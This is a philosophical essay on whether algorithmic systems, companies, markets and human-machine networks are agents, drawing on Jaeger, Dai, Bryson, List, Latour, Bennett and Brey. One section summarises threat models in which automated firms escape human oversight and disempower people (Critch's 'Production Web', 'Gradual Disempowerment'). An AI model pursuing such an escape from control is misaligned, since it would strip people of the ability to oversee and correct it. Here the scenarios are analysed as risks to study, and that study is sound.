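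3. Algorithms don't make or maintain themselves, and people supply their goals, their data and the machines they run on.
4. So algorithms are not agents.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. A living cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only because the cell keeps its internal chemistry within narrow limits. This requires a membrane with transport proteins, which the metabolism also produces. Each process depends on the others, and if the loop stops, the cell dies. Jaeger concludes that staying alive is the cell's basic goal, which nobody gave it. Having such a goal takes no thought or intention, so even bacteria qualify.

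Engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware so that one machine can run many programs, whereas in a cell the machinery that reads the genes is itself made by reading them. Instagram's scoring formula would be the same on different servers, and it doesn't build or repair any of them.

Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, but he thinks those purposes always come from a person, and he would rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry". He also grants that algorithms can choose between tasks without human intervention and model parts of the world. He accepts that programs can simulate self-producing systems, though he doubts a simulation could capture everything a living thing can do.

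Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a similar idea to ChatGPT. They test it against Barandiaran's conditions for minimal agency, which they treat as conditions for *autonomous* agency:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. ChatGPT fails, because people keep it running. It is even hard to say what "it" is, since one could mean the text being processed, the fixed operations that process it, or the hardware.
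- **Normativity:** things can go well or badly for the system by standards that arise from its own continued existence. ChatGPT fails again, because its developers chose the error measure that shaped it. It can often find mistakes in an earlier answer when someone asks, but it doesn't notice them unprompted.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings. A hospital patient whom a nurse is looking after benefits from what happens but isn't doing it. ChatGPT partly fails, because it waits for a prompt, although each word it produces then influences the next.

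Functionalists reject the requirement of self-maintenance. They hold that something is a mind or an agent because of how its internal states represent the world and lead from inputs to outputs, whatever it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. A language model can draw the same inference. It can't pick up the umbrella, but it can tell someone else to, or signal a car to close its roof window.

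Those who hold that agents must be alive reply that functionalism makes it too easy to qualify as an agent, because not every output is an action. For example, reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown into one by the wind is not. Functionalists can draw this distinction too, because the reach depends on what the person believes and wants, and the gust doesn't. So the example doesn't show that agents must be alive.

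A functionalist can also question whether the bacterium's goals are its own, since natural selection shaped what it swims towards, much as training shapes what a model produces. The best answer is probably that the bacterium starves if it swims the wrong way, whereas if Instagram's ranker orders posts badly, Meta loses money and the ranker loses nothing. That difference is real, but it may show only that the ranker has no *interests*. The disagreement depends on whether a thing can pursue a goal without benefiting from it, and we can't settle that with biology alone.

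The AI products of 2025 and 2026 make it harder to argue that AI systems fail the third condition than that they fail the other two. In 2024, Barandiaran and Almendros observed that language models connected to tools still did badly at tasks with many steps, because errors accumulate when no person catches them. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task only about 36% of the time. They left open whether such systems could at least behave as if they were agents. Newer products plan, check their own results and keep going over long tasks, so one prompt can start a long stretch of behaviour that the system largely steers. But a program that reconciles a company's accounts overnight still does nothing to keep itself in existence.

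A harder case would be a program that had to earn the money for its own servers or be shut down, because it would have something at stake in a fairly literal sense. Jaeger could reply that someone else set up the arrangement and that the program still doesn't build its own parts. That disagreement has little to do with how the program will behave, since anyone trying to predict it would assume either way that it will try to stay solvent.

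Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, because everything in their world is defined in advance. This claim now looks weaker than the rest of his case, because people routinely give algorithmic systems vague requests and get useful work back. He could call the results mimicry, but then no performance would count as evidence against the claim, and it would no longer be about what algorithms can do.

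If the argument from life works, it shows that present systems are not agents with goals *of their own*. It doesn't rule out agency in the ordinary goal-directed sense, in which a robot vacuum cleaner pursues a goal that its manufacturer chose, or in the legal sense. Jaeger says that an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent", but an estate agent at work also acts on behalf of a client. The estate agent has other goals too, but legal agency doesn't depend on them.

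The argument is also about algorithms, but an algorithmic system includes more than its algorithms. A feed's revenue pays for the engineers and servers that keep the feed running, and the company can go bankrupt. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that self-maintenance can occur above the level of metabolism, for example in a person's network of habits, so their conditions don't obviously exclude a company that contains a ranking algorithm.

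### The argument from reasons

One can also deny that a ranker is an agent without appealing to cells. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) contrasts two conceptions of agency. One, the *mechanistic* conception, defines agency by what a system can do with information. Dai takes the definition from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that an agent has states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how it requires them to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. A language model plausibly qualifies, since its weights and activations represent things, the prompt and fine-tuning specify what to aim for, and it acts by producing text.

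On the *volitional* conception, which Dai takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, this leaves out what matters most. Taylor distinguishes weak evaluation, judging which option has the better result, from strong evaluation, judging what kind of person one would become by choosing it. Someone may refuse to do something cowardly because she wants to be brave, even if nobody would ever know. Her purposes are also *original*, in that they are her own and don't depend on what someone else is using her for. Taylor contrasts her with a computer calculating a payroll. The computer's purpose is *derivative*, because if another person ran exactly the same program to calculate digits of pi, the computer would be calculating pi.

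The argument can be put like this:

1. An agent in the full sense evaluates its own motives and acts on original purposes.
2. The purposes of AI systems derive from the people who build and use them.
3. Making a system more capable doesn't make its purposes original.
4. So AI systems are not agents in the full sense, and better performance won't make them so.

The third premise makes the argument hard to refute by pointing to new developments in AI. Dai considers Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. She allows that this might resemble strong evaluation, since it favours one version of the model over another on moral grounds, but people wrote the principles.

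People don't invent their principles from nothing either. A child learns from her parents that courage is admirable, and we still say that the value becomes her own. A defender of the volitional view needs to explain what it means for a value to become someone's own, without simply adding that this can't happen to software. Dai concedes that no experiment can establish whether strong evaluation or original purpose is present, so the second premise rests on how people make AI systems rather than on test results.

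Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, takes a functionalist approach. She imagines an extraterrestrial who can speak English and interact with people, and asks whether its standing as a moral agent would change if its brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. She argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness and that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent. But she also argues that the language models and reinforcement learning systems she examined lack mental states and therefore can't act intentionally. She and Dai agree about those systems but disagree about whether a later system's capabilities could make it an agent.

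Systems that plan over long tasks leave more to the software, but mostly the choice of means. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* discusses laboratories in which an AI system generates hypotheses, then designs and runs experiments on a robotic platform. One could equally call such a laboratory autonomous, because no researcher needs to step in, or a higher level of automation, because its training and equipment largely fix how it works. Van Lier doesn't choose between these descriptions. Similarly, an AI agent that books flights or repairs code may set many intermediate goals that nobody mentioned, but on Taylor's account those goals are still derivative if they serve a task that someone assigned.

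Dai offers a second argument for readers who prefer the mechanistic conception. List and Pettit say that an agent can be held morally responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and has control over which one it takes. Dai doubts that models have this control, since a model that writes "action A is better than action B" hasn't performed either action. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because many products can now send emails or make payments themselves.

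Her other point has held up better and matters more for diffuse effects. Even where a language model has control, it controls only single pieces of text, so it could be responsible at most for those and not for the broader patterns of harm that emerge from them. Feeds have the same problem, because when a feed drifts towards arguments over several months, no single ranking contains the drift.

Dai would replace the agent with the *political process* that produced the system. "Political" here means that people with conflicting goals contend over an outcome, and that each person's goals deserve respect. The legitimacy of the process then becomes a question in its own right, since someone who voted for the losing side may still have consented to the election. Developers who train a model on people's preferences turn many one-off choices into a rule for every later case, but the people who made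 those choices may never have wanted the rule. For example, users of a feed each click on an argument now and then, the tuning procedure turns those clicks into weights, and the feed shows everyone more arguments.

She also recommends judging systems by the standards of a particular use. Patients hold a doctor accountable to standards of medical practice without first deciding whether the doctor is a good person. Similarly, one can ask whether a chatbot would make a competent therapist without judging its character.

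Treating a feed as a process rather than an agent seems a better way to examine it than asking about its morals, because it directs attention to who chose the metrics and whose clicks counted. It is less useful for predicting what the feed will do next month. Describing the feed as a process with thousands of contributors also doesn't by itself show which of them should have acted differently.

Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, also want to keep the focus on people. They would reserve the term "moral agent" for humans, and they oppose the growing habit of applying it to AI systems, which they examine in the work of Luciano Floridi, Deborah Johnson and Peter-Paul Verbeek. Reserving the term would prevent some confusion, since Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent doesn't require responsibility. But a rule about vocabulary proves little. This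 one would exclude companies and a future system that met all of Semler's conditions, so it needs an argument for why only humans should qualify.

The argument from reasons counts against algorithmic systems being agents in the standard philosophical sense, that is, beings that act intentionally and for reasons. If moral agency requires that kind of action, the argument also counts against their being moral agents. It does not rule out agency in the goal-directed sense, and Dai accepts that AI systems may well be mechanistic agents.

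### The argument from social practice

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, starts from what societies do when they hold someone responsible. In the slides for a 2026 talk, Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, defines an agent as "any vector of change", which is the weakest sense of the word. Moral agents, however, are those whom a society considers responsible for their actions, and responsibility is something that the members of a society assign to one another, as peers, in order to uphold it. Together with Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, this gives the following argument:

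1. Moral agents are those whom a society can hold to account.
2. A society can hold something to account only if penalties and persuasion affect what it does.
3. Penalties and persuasion don't affect software in the required way.
4. So software is not a moral agent.

Schmitz and Bryson explain the second premise through the civil service. Officials have their own opinions, but they mostly follow the rules of the office, partly because they value their pay, rank and freedom. In people, this responsiveness depends on the capacity to suffer, but the institution needs only the responsiveness. A program that assesses benefit claims has no career to protect, and it is unclear what one would punish. Schmitz and Bryson also reject the idea of some number of AI systems replacing some number of staff, because the systems can't be counted that way. If one model handles ten thousand claims at once, it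 isn't obvious how many officials it counts as.

Organisations fit Bryson's account quite well, because it doesn't require life. She sorts things by whether they can know and carry out the law and by whether they are unique and vulnerable, and she puts many corporations in the same group as most humans. She puts shell companies in a different group, presumably because a company with no assets has nothing to lose. Organisations do count against the view that only living things can be held to account, since a company isn't alive and feels nothing, yet courts fine companies and companies change their behaviour.

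Bryson's examples also show how software might come to qualify. She groups "intelligent law systems" with shell companies, which suggests that software may one day be able to follow the law while having nothing to lose. She groups "badly designed AI" with animals, and her example is a system with no autosave, which is vulnerable only because nobody kept a copy. Someone could therefore build software that was both vulnerable and able to follow the law. Bryson thinks people have a duty not to build AI to which they would owe duties, so the third premise describes both how software is now and how she thinks it should stay.

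Legal penalties mostly work in advance. A driver slows down at a speed camera without ever having paid a fine. Software can respond to penalties too. Donald Michie's matchbox machine loses beads when it loses a game, and reinforcement learning works on a similar principle. But a ranker that learns only from its results has to show harmful posts before a penalty can change what it does.

Recent AI agents are a harder case because they can read a rule and change their plans before breaking it, so in a thin sense one can persuade them. However, whoever runs the software can delete the rule or restore a copy from before the correction. An employer can't similarly erase what an official learned from going to prison. A sanction on the software lasts only as long as its operator wants it to, so lasting change requires pressure on the operator.

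The argument from social practice applies only to moral agency. Schmitz and Bryson are willing to call AI systems "ordinary" agents, meaning active things without moral status, and their argument is compatible with these systems having goals, plans or even reasons. Like Floridi and Sanders, they hold that software can be the source of a harm and that blaming it is pointless. They disagree with Floridi and Sanders over whether "moral agent" is a good name for such a source.

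If software can't be responsible for what it does, there may be nobody who is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Andreas Matthias's argument that the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements in which responsibility gets lost "ethics sinks", and argue that they result from design decisions, not from AI itself. They recommend that public bodies keep clear human lines of accountability, make sure staff can check whether a system is working correctly, and introduce AI only where it doesn't undermine the body's legitimacy or long-term stability.

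That advice suits a benefits office, where a minister answers for the people who answer for the program. It is harder to apply to a city's rents when several landlords use different pricing programs that respond to one another. Each landlord may have a clear line of accountability for its own program, but that accountability doesn't extend to the overall rise in rents.

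## The view that whole organisations, markets and networks are the agents

A city's rents can rise a great deal even if each landlord's pricing program raises them only slightly. One response is to attribute the rise to an agent larger than any landlord, such as the company that sells the programs or the rental market as a whole. People already talk as if such agents exist when they say that Meta wants its users to stay longer, or that the market has decided what a flat is worth. Several philosophers think that a company can literally want something, but it is harder to show that a market can.

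### How a group can hold a view of its own

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) argues that firms, courts and states can be agents over and above their members. List relies on the three conditions behind Dai's mechanistic conception, which he and Philip Pettit set out in *Group Agency* (2011). They require an agent to represent the world, have goals and be able to act on its representations and goals. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and some theories of international relations treat governments the same way. List thinks these explanations need those attributions. If so, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that firms really have beliefs and goals, just as we believe in gravity because physics needs it.

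One objection is that we can explain what organisations do without treating them as agents. "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" may just be short for a longer statement about what Microsoft's managers intend. The best reply comes from the discursive dilemma, a problem about voting.

Suppose three managers must decide whether to withdraw a new ranking formula from a feed. They agree that they should withdraw it if it shows people more arguments ($p$) and if seeing more arguments harms people ($q$), but not otherwise. Writing $r$ for "we should withdraw it", they all accept

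$$r \leftrightarrow (p \wedge q)$$

They then vote on all three propositions.

| | Shows more arguments ($p$) | Arguments do harm ($q$) | Withdraw it ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each manager's are consistent. By majority vote, the committee believes that the formula shows more arguments and that arguments do harm, yet it refuses to withdraw the formula.

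The managers can avoid this by voting only on the premises and letting the conclusion follow. The committee then withdraws the formula, although two of its three members think it should stay. They can instead vote only on the conclusion and keep the formula. But then the committee can't use the premises to explain its decision, since a majority accepts both premises.

The gap is wider if the managers add a third condition, that the company can afford the withdrawal, and each of them rejects a different condition. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so a committee that votes on premises will withdraw the formula even though none of its members thinks it should.

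Majority voting is only one example. List cites formal results showing that if a group is to be rational as a whole, its judgement on a proposition can't in general depend only on what its members think about that proposition. Their views on all the connected propositions, taken together, may still fix the group's judgement. To predict whether the committee will withdraw the formula, one needs to know the managers' views on the premises and the procedure they follow, as well as how many of them want to withdraw it.

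The committee's judgements constrain what it does next, unlike a coin toss, which could also produce a decision that nobody favoured. If the committee has concluded that arguments do harm, and an engineer shows that another formula also spreads them, it has to withdraw that formula too or change its mind. A sceptic can still say that the committee's "judgement" is just the output of a rule that three people agreed to use, but this constraint makes the committee's beliefs more than a summary of its members' beliefs. It doesn't show that the committee has experiences or feelings.

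Acting together is not enough for this kind of agency. List excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and also workers on strike, even if the strikers share an intention and achieve something none could achieve alone. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the work of the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. That account seems to fit a strike well, and treating the strikers as a further agent explains nothing more. It fits the committee less well. The members share an intention to follow the procedure, but the decision to withdraw the formula may match none of their views about the formula.

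### Companies and their software

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, in which the "hardware" is social instead of electronic. A company takes in information from many sources, combines it according to rules and acts on the result, much as a computer program might. List is a functionalist about agency, so he thinks that neurons, chips and committees could all support it. In the title of her keynote at the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, Kendy Hess similarly described organisational structure as "AI technology".

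List also notes that a group agent consists of people, whereas people usually only design an AI system and put it into operation. A company can act only if some of its members do, but a feed ranker can keep ordering posts without its builders doing anything.

The operation behind a large feed has both kinds of hardware. Learned models and live tests represent how users behave, the main metrics specify what the company wants, and engineers and automatic tuning use both to adjust the weights. Together they meet List's three conditions fairly easily. The click-prediction model doesn't meet them alone, because it has no goal that its predictions serve.

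Including the software also widens the gap between a company's judgements and its employees' opinions. Suppose a model's estimate replaces Carla's vote on whether the formula shows more arguments. The procedure still produces a judgement, but it no longer depends only on what people think. An employee might learn from a dashboard what her company "believes" about its users, and find that no colleague had believed it before.

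However, not everyone who affects the feed is a member of the group agent. Users' clicks are evidence that changes the company's beliefs, as rainfall changes a farmer's, but users don't take part in the procedure by which the company decides how to respond.

By contrast, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It sets aside questions about minds, as well as theories that spread agency across people and things, such as actor-network theory. Something is an actor in the paper's sense if others must organise their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and can't easily bypass it. In the paper's example, when a bank freezes an account because a fraud detection system flagged it, one actor is responding to another.

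On List's account, the fraud detection system could just as well be part of the bank, like a department whose reports the bank acts on. Which description is better probably depends on who controls the criteria. If the bank's own committee sets the threshold and reviews the mistakes, the system looks like part of the bank's procedure. If fifty banks rent the same system and none of them can change it, it makes more sense to treat the system, or the system and its vendor together, as something outside the banks that they have to deal with.

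*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that some organised groups are also *moral* agents, and that their responsibility doesn't reduce to that of their members. This view has consequences for corporate liability. Counting a company as an agent doesn't settle which of its effects it intended. A company can have firm views about watch time without having a view about whether its feed sets people against one another, if nobody raised that question at a meeting.

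### Is a market an agent?

A market's behaviour can be surprisingly coherent even though no central body makes its decisions. Someone with incoherent preferences might pay a dollar to swap a pear for an apple, another to swap the apple for an orange, and a third to swap the orange for the original pear. Economists call this a money pump. It's hard to exploit a currency market in this way. If changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars made a profit, traders would keep doing it until exchange rates moved enough to eliminate the profit.

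A market arguably behaves like an agent with stable preferences, even though it consists of people who want different things. AI researchers have disagreed about how coherent markets are. Resisting a money pump only means that a system doesn't waste resources. A fully coherent agent would also accept any set of deals that was certain to leave it better off, and markets often don't.

Suppose a city offers to move a bus stop from Ana's building to Ben's, which would cost Ana $100 a month and earn Ben $300. It also offers to move a park entrance from Ben's to Ana's, which would cost Ben $100 and earn Ana $300. Each change needs both landlords' consent. If they consider the offers one at a time, Ana blocks the first and Ben blocks the second. Together, the changes would have left each of them $200 a month better off. Someone who owned both buildings would have accepted both offers.

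A market's apparent preferences also depend on who owns what. Two cities might have the same number of flats at the same prices, but in one the owners are investors and in the other they are families who have lived there for decades. A buyer who offers 10% above the going price for a thousand flats would probably get them in the first city but not in the second. This difficulty would go away if we said that a market has preferences about who gets what, not about totals. But that wouldn't help with the bus stop and the park entrance, because there the market passes up an outcome that both landlords prefer.

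The standard reply is that clever landlords would prevent this, either by accepting the two offers as a package or by having one compensate the other. This seems right if the landlords can bargain and trust each other to keep the bargain. But such agreements are how a market's participants could come to act as one agent, and most markets have no way for all their participants to make them. If the landlords set up an association that could make these agreements, the association would be a better candidate for the agent than the market.

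Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They call a market a coordination mechanism rather than an actor, because its results come from many separate decisions and there is no recognisable place where the market itself decides or acts. Their first test for an actor doesn't exclude markets, since landlords organise their behaviour around market rents and can't easily bypass them. But they also require an actor to be an organised entity with definite boundaries and outputs that others can attribute to it, which does exclude markets.

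That requirement is sound, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are too confident that AI systems meet it. They say AI systems have identifiable boundaries, such as a specific algorithm and its training data. A feed that managers, users and a search procedure keep changing has no such boundary.

### Processes that survive a change of participants

Even if a market isn't an agent, it may still produce outcomes that no participant can stop. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) calls processes of this kind RAAPs. They tend towards a certain outcome regardless of which participants carry out which steps.

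His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

Critch thinks that such processes usually persist because of a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from the usual course. Rents in a city with several pricing programs could have one. If a program sets one building's rents low while nearby rents stay high, it will soon raise them again because the building can charge more. A landlord who changes vendors gets a different program that responds to the same nearby rents. Claiming that there is a loop is stronger than claiming that the rise in rents has many causes, because the loop also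 undoes attempts to opt out.

His main scenario is the "Production Web", a story about how people could lose control of the economy:

1. Technology companies sell software that does most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can negotiate and deliver faster than firms that people run.
3. Regulators can't follow what these firms are doing, and even their boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people. Goods are cheap, so it is hard to prove harm in court.
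4. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the original the firms abandon them. Every version ends the same way, because competition rewards whoever automates next. He concludes that making each system behave well may not be enough, and that people should also try to reduce the competitive pressure. He considers the two interventions complementary, and compares describing the participants and the process to describing a body in terms of its chemistry and its biology.

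He nevertheless declines to call the process an agent, because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it's worth. For readers who want to call it one, he sketches a definition on which such a process is an agent if its boundary cuts across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, and if it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of those agents. On this definition, the walk to the restaurant might be an agent as well as the walkers. Not much would follow from calling the walk an agent, which supports his decision.

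The main objection in the comments on his post was that his story works only if at least some of the individual AI systems go wrong. If an automated chief executive really served its shareholders, it would warn them that the firm was about to destroy their drinking water. It could also propose an agreement with other firms whose systems had reached the same conclusion. The governments of the largest economies could enforce such an agreement and would have strong reasons to do so.

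Some commenters also doubted that competition would punish firms that look after people. Suppose an owner reinvests 95% of her income and spends the rest on human needs, while her rivals reinvest 99%. If they all earn the same return, her wealth will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time theirs has grown 10,000-fold, so it will have fallen by only about a third relative to theirs. One reviewer of the post thought Critch overstated how quickly inefficient firms lose out, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel.

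The best defence of the story is that it doesn't require the software to betray anyone. Each board might tell its automated chief executive to check in less often because the meetings slow the firm down. The software could warn the board that this was risky and then obey. Every board might wish the others would stop doing this, but none might be able to arrange it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether good advice would help people cooperate, which the story can't settle. Firms do compete, but it is a conjecture that competition would override the interests of everyone who owns or governs them.

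*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes a slower loss of human influence, which again no single actor need cause. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, buy, vote and take part. A government that depends on workers' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep those workers healthy and educated. As AI systems take over more of the work, that reason weakens, and so do deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, since those with economic power can influence politics and culture.

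The objection to Critch's story applies here too. People with trustworthy AI advisers could see the drift coming and use their remaining votes and property to resist it. But on this account, they might fail even with good advice, because their bargaining power would be shrinking at the same time. The argument leaves open the empirical questions of how fast that power would shrink and whether people would act before it was too small to matter.

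### What separates a group agent from a pattern

Companies also survive the loss of almost any participant. If a manager resigns, another takes over the same targets. So persistence alone can't distinguish a company that is an agent from a rise in rents that isn't. The difference is that the company has a procedure for forming and revising its own judgements.

Suppose researchers show that rents in a city have risen far more than landlords' costs. A landlords' association could discuss the finding, conclude that its members should stop using a certain program, and tell them so. It could also reject the finding, and that too would be the association's decision. Landlords who only respond to one another's prices might all agree with the research, but they have no process for turning their separate opinions into a joint conclusion that changes what they all do.

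Prediction markets are a harder case, because they do seem to form judgements. People trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Suppose one contract pays $1 if $p$ is true, another pays $1 if $q$ is true, and a third pays $1 if both are. If the first two trade at 67 cents each and the third at 10 cents, a trader can sell the first two, buy the third and make at least 24 cents whatever happens. Such trades move the prices until this profit disappears, so the market corrects a kind of inconsistency that three managers taking majority votes would leave in place.

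A prediction market produces estimates, but it has no goals that they serve. Its traders use the prices for their own purposes, and nobody acts on them on the market's behalf. A company that tied its decisions to such a market would have a better claim to be an agent, and the market would be part of how it decides. Group agency therefore requires judgements about what to do, and something that carries them out.

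This also makes group agency easier to lose than a list of conditions might suggest. The boards in the Production Web still formally exist, but they can no longer find out what their firms are doing or change it. The firms might still be agents because of their software, even though the people who supposedly direct them no longer do. One can also ask whether many copies of one model acting together have a way to reach and revise a common decision, or only react to one another.

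A company that runs a feed can usually pass this test, since someone can raise the drift towards arguments as a problem and the company can change its metrics in response. Until someone does, the company has caused the drift without deciding on it. If it then looks at the evidence and keeps the same metrics, it has chosen to allow the drift, even if the ranking software hasn't changed.

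## The view that agency lies in relations between people and systems

A company that keeps its metrics after learning what they do has made a choice, but the effect still depends on other people. If viewers ignored arguments, the same metrics would fill the feed with something else. According to relational accounts, which start from this dependence, people and software produce such effects together. On most of these accounts, it is therefore a mistake to look for agency inside any one participant.

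### Actor-network theory

The best-known relational account is actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour and others developed to study science and technology. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, illustrates it with a town that can slow its traffic by posting a police officer to wave cars down, putting up a sign, or building a speed bump. Latour said all three carry a program of action, roughly that any car on this street goes no faster than 30 miles an hour. He called anything that carries such a program an agent or "actant", so both the officer and the speed bump count.

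Latour then argued that no actant acts alone. Suppose a driver puts on her seat belt because a light flashes on the dashboard. The light depends on the engineers who designed it and on the police who check seat belts. Latour held that people depend on things in the same way, since the driver might not have buckled up without the light. On his view the action belongs to the whole network, and anyone who attributes it to one member is only choosing where to focus.

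It doesn't obviously follow that everything an action depends on shares in the agency. A violinist can't play without a violin, but we don't usually say that the violin is playing. Latour could accept the violin as an actor because, as Timaite and Castelle (2025) explain in *Agents Without Agency*, an actor in this theory is whatever makes a difference. That is close to the weakest sense of "agent", any cause of change, and nobody needs to dispute that a violin is an actor in that sense. The controversial claim is that people and things deserve the same treatment. Brey notes that even Peter-Paul Verbeek, who defends much of Latour's position, rejects it.

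### The blackout of August 2003

In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), a work of political theory, Bennett uses the blackout of 14 August 2003 to argue that agency can belong to an *assemblage*, an ad hoc grouping of people and things with no central head. The power failure spread across parts of the United States and Canada, affecting 50 million people and shutting down more than a hundred power plants.

The failure began when several generators in Ohio and Michigan disconnected from the grid for unrelated reasons, which changed the flow of current. A brush fire burnt one transmission line and other lines touched trees. The remaining lines had to carry more current and overloaded. More plants then disconnected to avoid damage, which put more strain on those still running. In one minute, twenty generators along Lake Erie disconnected. Power that had been flowing along the lake's southern shore reversed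 direction and ran in a loop from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan.

Bennett also describes a slower cause. A grid needs *reactive power*, which maintains the voltage but doesn't turn any motors. It fades over distance, so plants need to produce it near where it will be used. In 1992 a US law separated the production of electricity from its distribution, and companies began to trade much more power over long distances. Heavily loaded lines use up more reactive power. The plants could have produced extra, but then they would have had less ordinary power to sell, and the transmission companies couldn't compel them. This led to a shortage that the law's supporters hadn't anticipated.

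Bennett attributes the blackout less to an agent than to "a doing and an effecting by a human-nonhuman assemblage". The assemblage includes electrons, trees, computer programs, profit motives and legislation. She says moral responsibility applies to it only loosely and blame "will not quite stick".

An obvious objection to this view is that it leaves nobody to blame. In *Problems with Bennett's Vibrant Matter*, Cubitt (2010) takes Bennett to be arguing that FirstEnergy, the company on whose lines the failure began, was not responsible. A FirstEnergy spokesman had said something similar in the company's defence, insisting that any analysis should consider large, unplanned movements of power along unintended routes.

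Bennett replies that her view weakens blame but widens the search for the sources of harm beyond selfish intentions to include energy policy and habits of consumption. She still faults FirstEnergy and other traders, who she says had been milking the grid, partly by illegal means, without maintaining it. In an interview, Synthetic Zero's *Agency, Nature and Emergent Properties* (2013), she adds that the agency of assemblages is not the strong kind that people traditionally attribute to humans or God.

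This reply defends her against the charge of excusing FirstEnergy, but it doesn't explain how to move from listing sources to judging any of them. Bennett writes that preventing future blackouts will require Congress to stand up to industry and reactive power to "do its part", as long as it doesn't have to travel too far. Congress could take that advice, but the limits of reactive power are a fact that Congress has to plan around.

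### Moral factors

Brey wants to keep Latour's insight without calling speed bumps agents. He thinks we should judge a concept by what it reveals and what it hides. Calling artefacts moral agents reveals that they aren't morally neutral. For example, a computer network that gives extra bandwidth to random users is less fair than one that treats everyone equally, even if nobody behaves differently as a result. But calling artefacts agents also hides the difference between doing something for a reason and merely causing it. Cars slow down at a speed bump because designers and traffic controllers intended them to, and the bump itself has no intentions.

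He therefore proposes *structural ethics*, the study of whole arrangements of people and things, alongside the ordinary ethics of individual conduct. A *moral factor* is anything that helps determine a morally significant outcome or behaviour. A factor is positive or negative relative to some principle, and either intentional or accidental. If the principle is safe driving, a speed bump is a positive intentional factor. A pothole that makes drivers slow down is a positive accidental one, and oil that someone deliberately spills on the road is a negative intentional one.

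The method mostly leads to redesign. To find out whether a CCTV system protects people's privacy, Brey would examine the software, the operators, the rules they follow and the room where they watch the screens, and any of these might need to change. The same analysis can help assign responsibility, but only people can bear it.

For a feed, the method would start from a principle, such as that a feed shouldn't set its users against one another. A heavy weight on comments might then be a negative factor, and an accidental one if the engineers only wanted livelier conversations. If they later learn that the weight causes quarrels and leave it alone, the factor remains accidental because they still don't intend the quarrels, but their moral position has changed. Brey's categories need a further distinction for harms that people foresee and accept.

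Brey also restricts moral agency to adult, rational human beings and treats organisations as parts of networks, but List argues that some organised groups are morally responsible in their own right. If a committee followed its procedure and reached a decision that none of its members favoured, Brey would have to divide all the responsibility among the members.

### Agency as impact

A 2024 proposal called "agency as impact" keeps the word "agent" and applies it broadly. It grew out of a criticism of rules that require human oversight of AI. Those rules are based on the assumption that an operator's capacity for judgement will shape what happens, but operators can also get tired, lose skills through disuse and trust the machine too much. The proposal therefore defines agents by their actual impact on the people who describe them as agents, whatever their inner capacities.

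Suppose two doctors examine the same patient with the same kind of ultrasound scanner. One bases her diagnosis on the images and the other disregards them. On this view, the scanner is an agent only in the first case, although it produced the same images in both. Dice are agents when someone throws them to decide what to wear. The view applies to people too, so a technician has more agency in a company that takes her ideas seriously than in one that ignores them.

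This account allows agents at every level at once, whereas Latour's theory reserves agency for whole networks. If only whole networks were agents, a radar operator and her radar would together count as an agent only until someone noticed that they belonged to a military unit. The unit would then lose its agency to the army, and the army to an alliance. The account grades agency by the impact an agent has through six channels: setting goals, sensing, evaluating information, acting, designing and regulating. A commander who sets the goals but always follows a targeting system's recommendations may have less agency than the system, although people usually assume that whoever sets the goals has the most.

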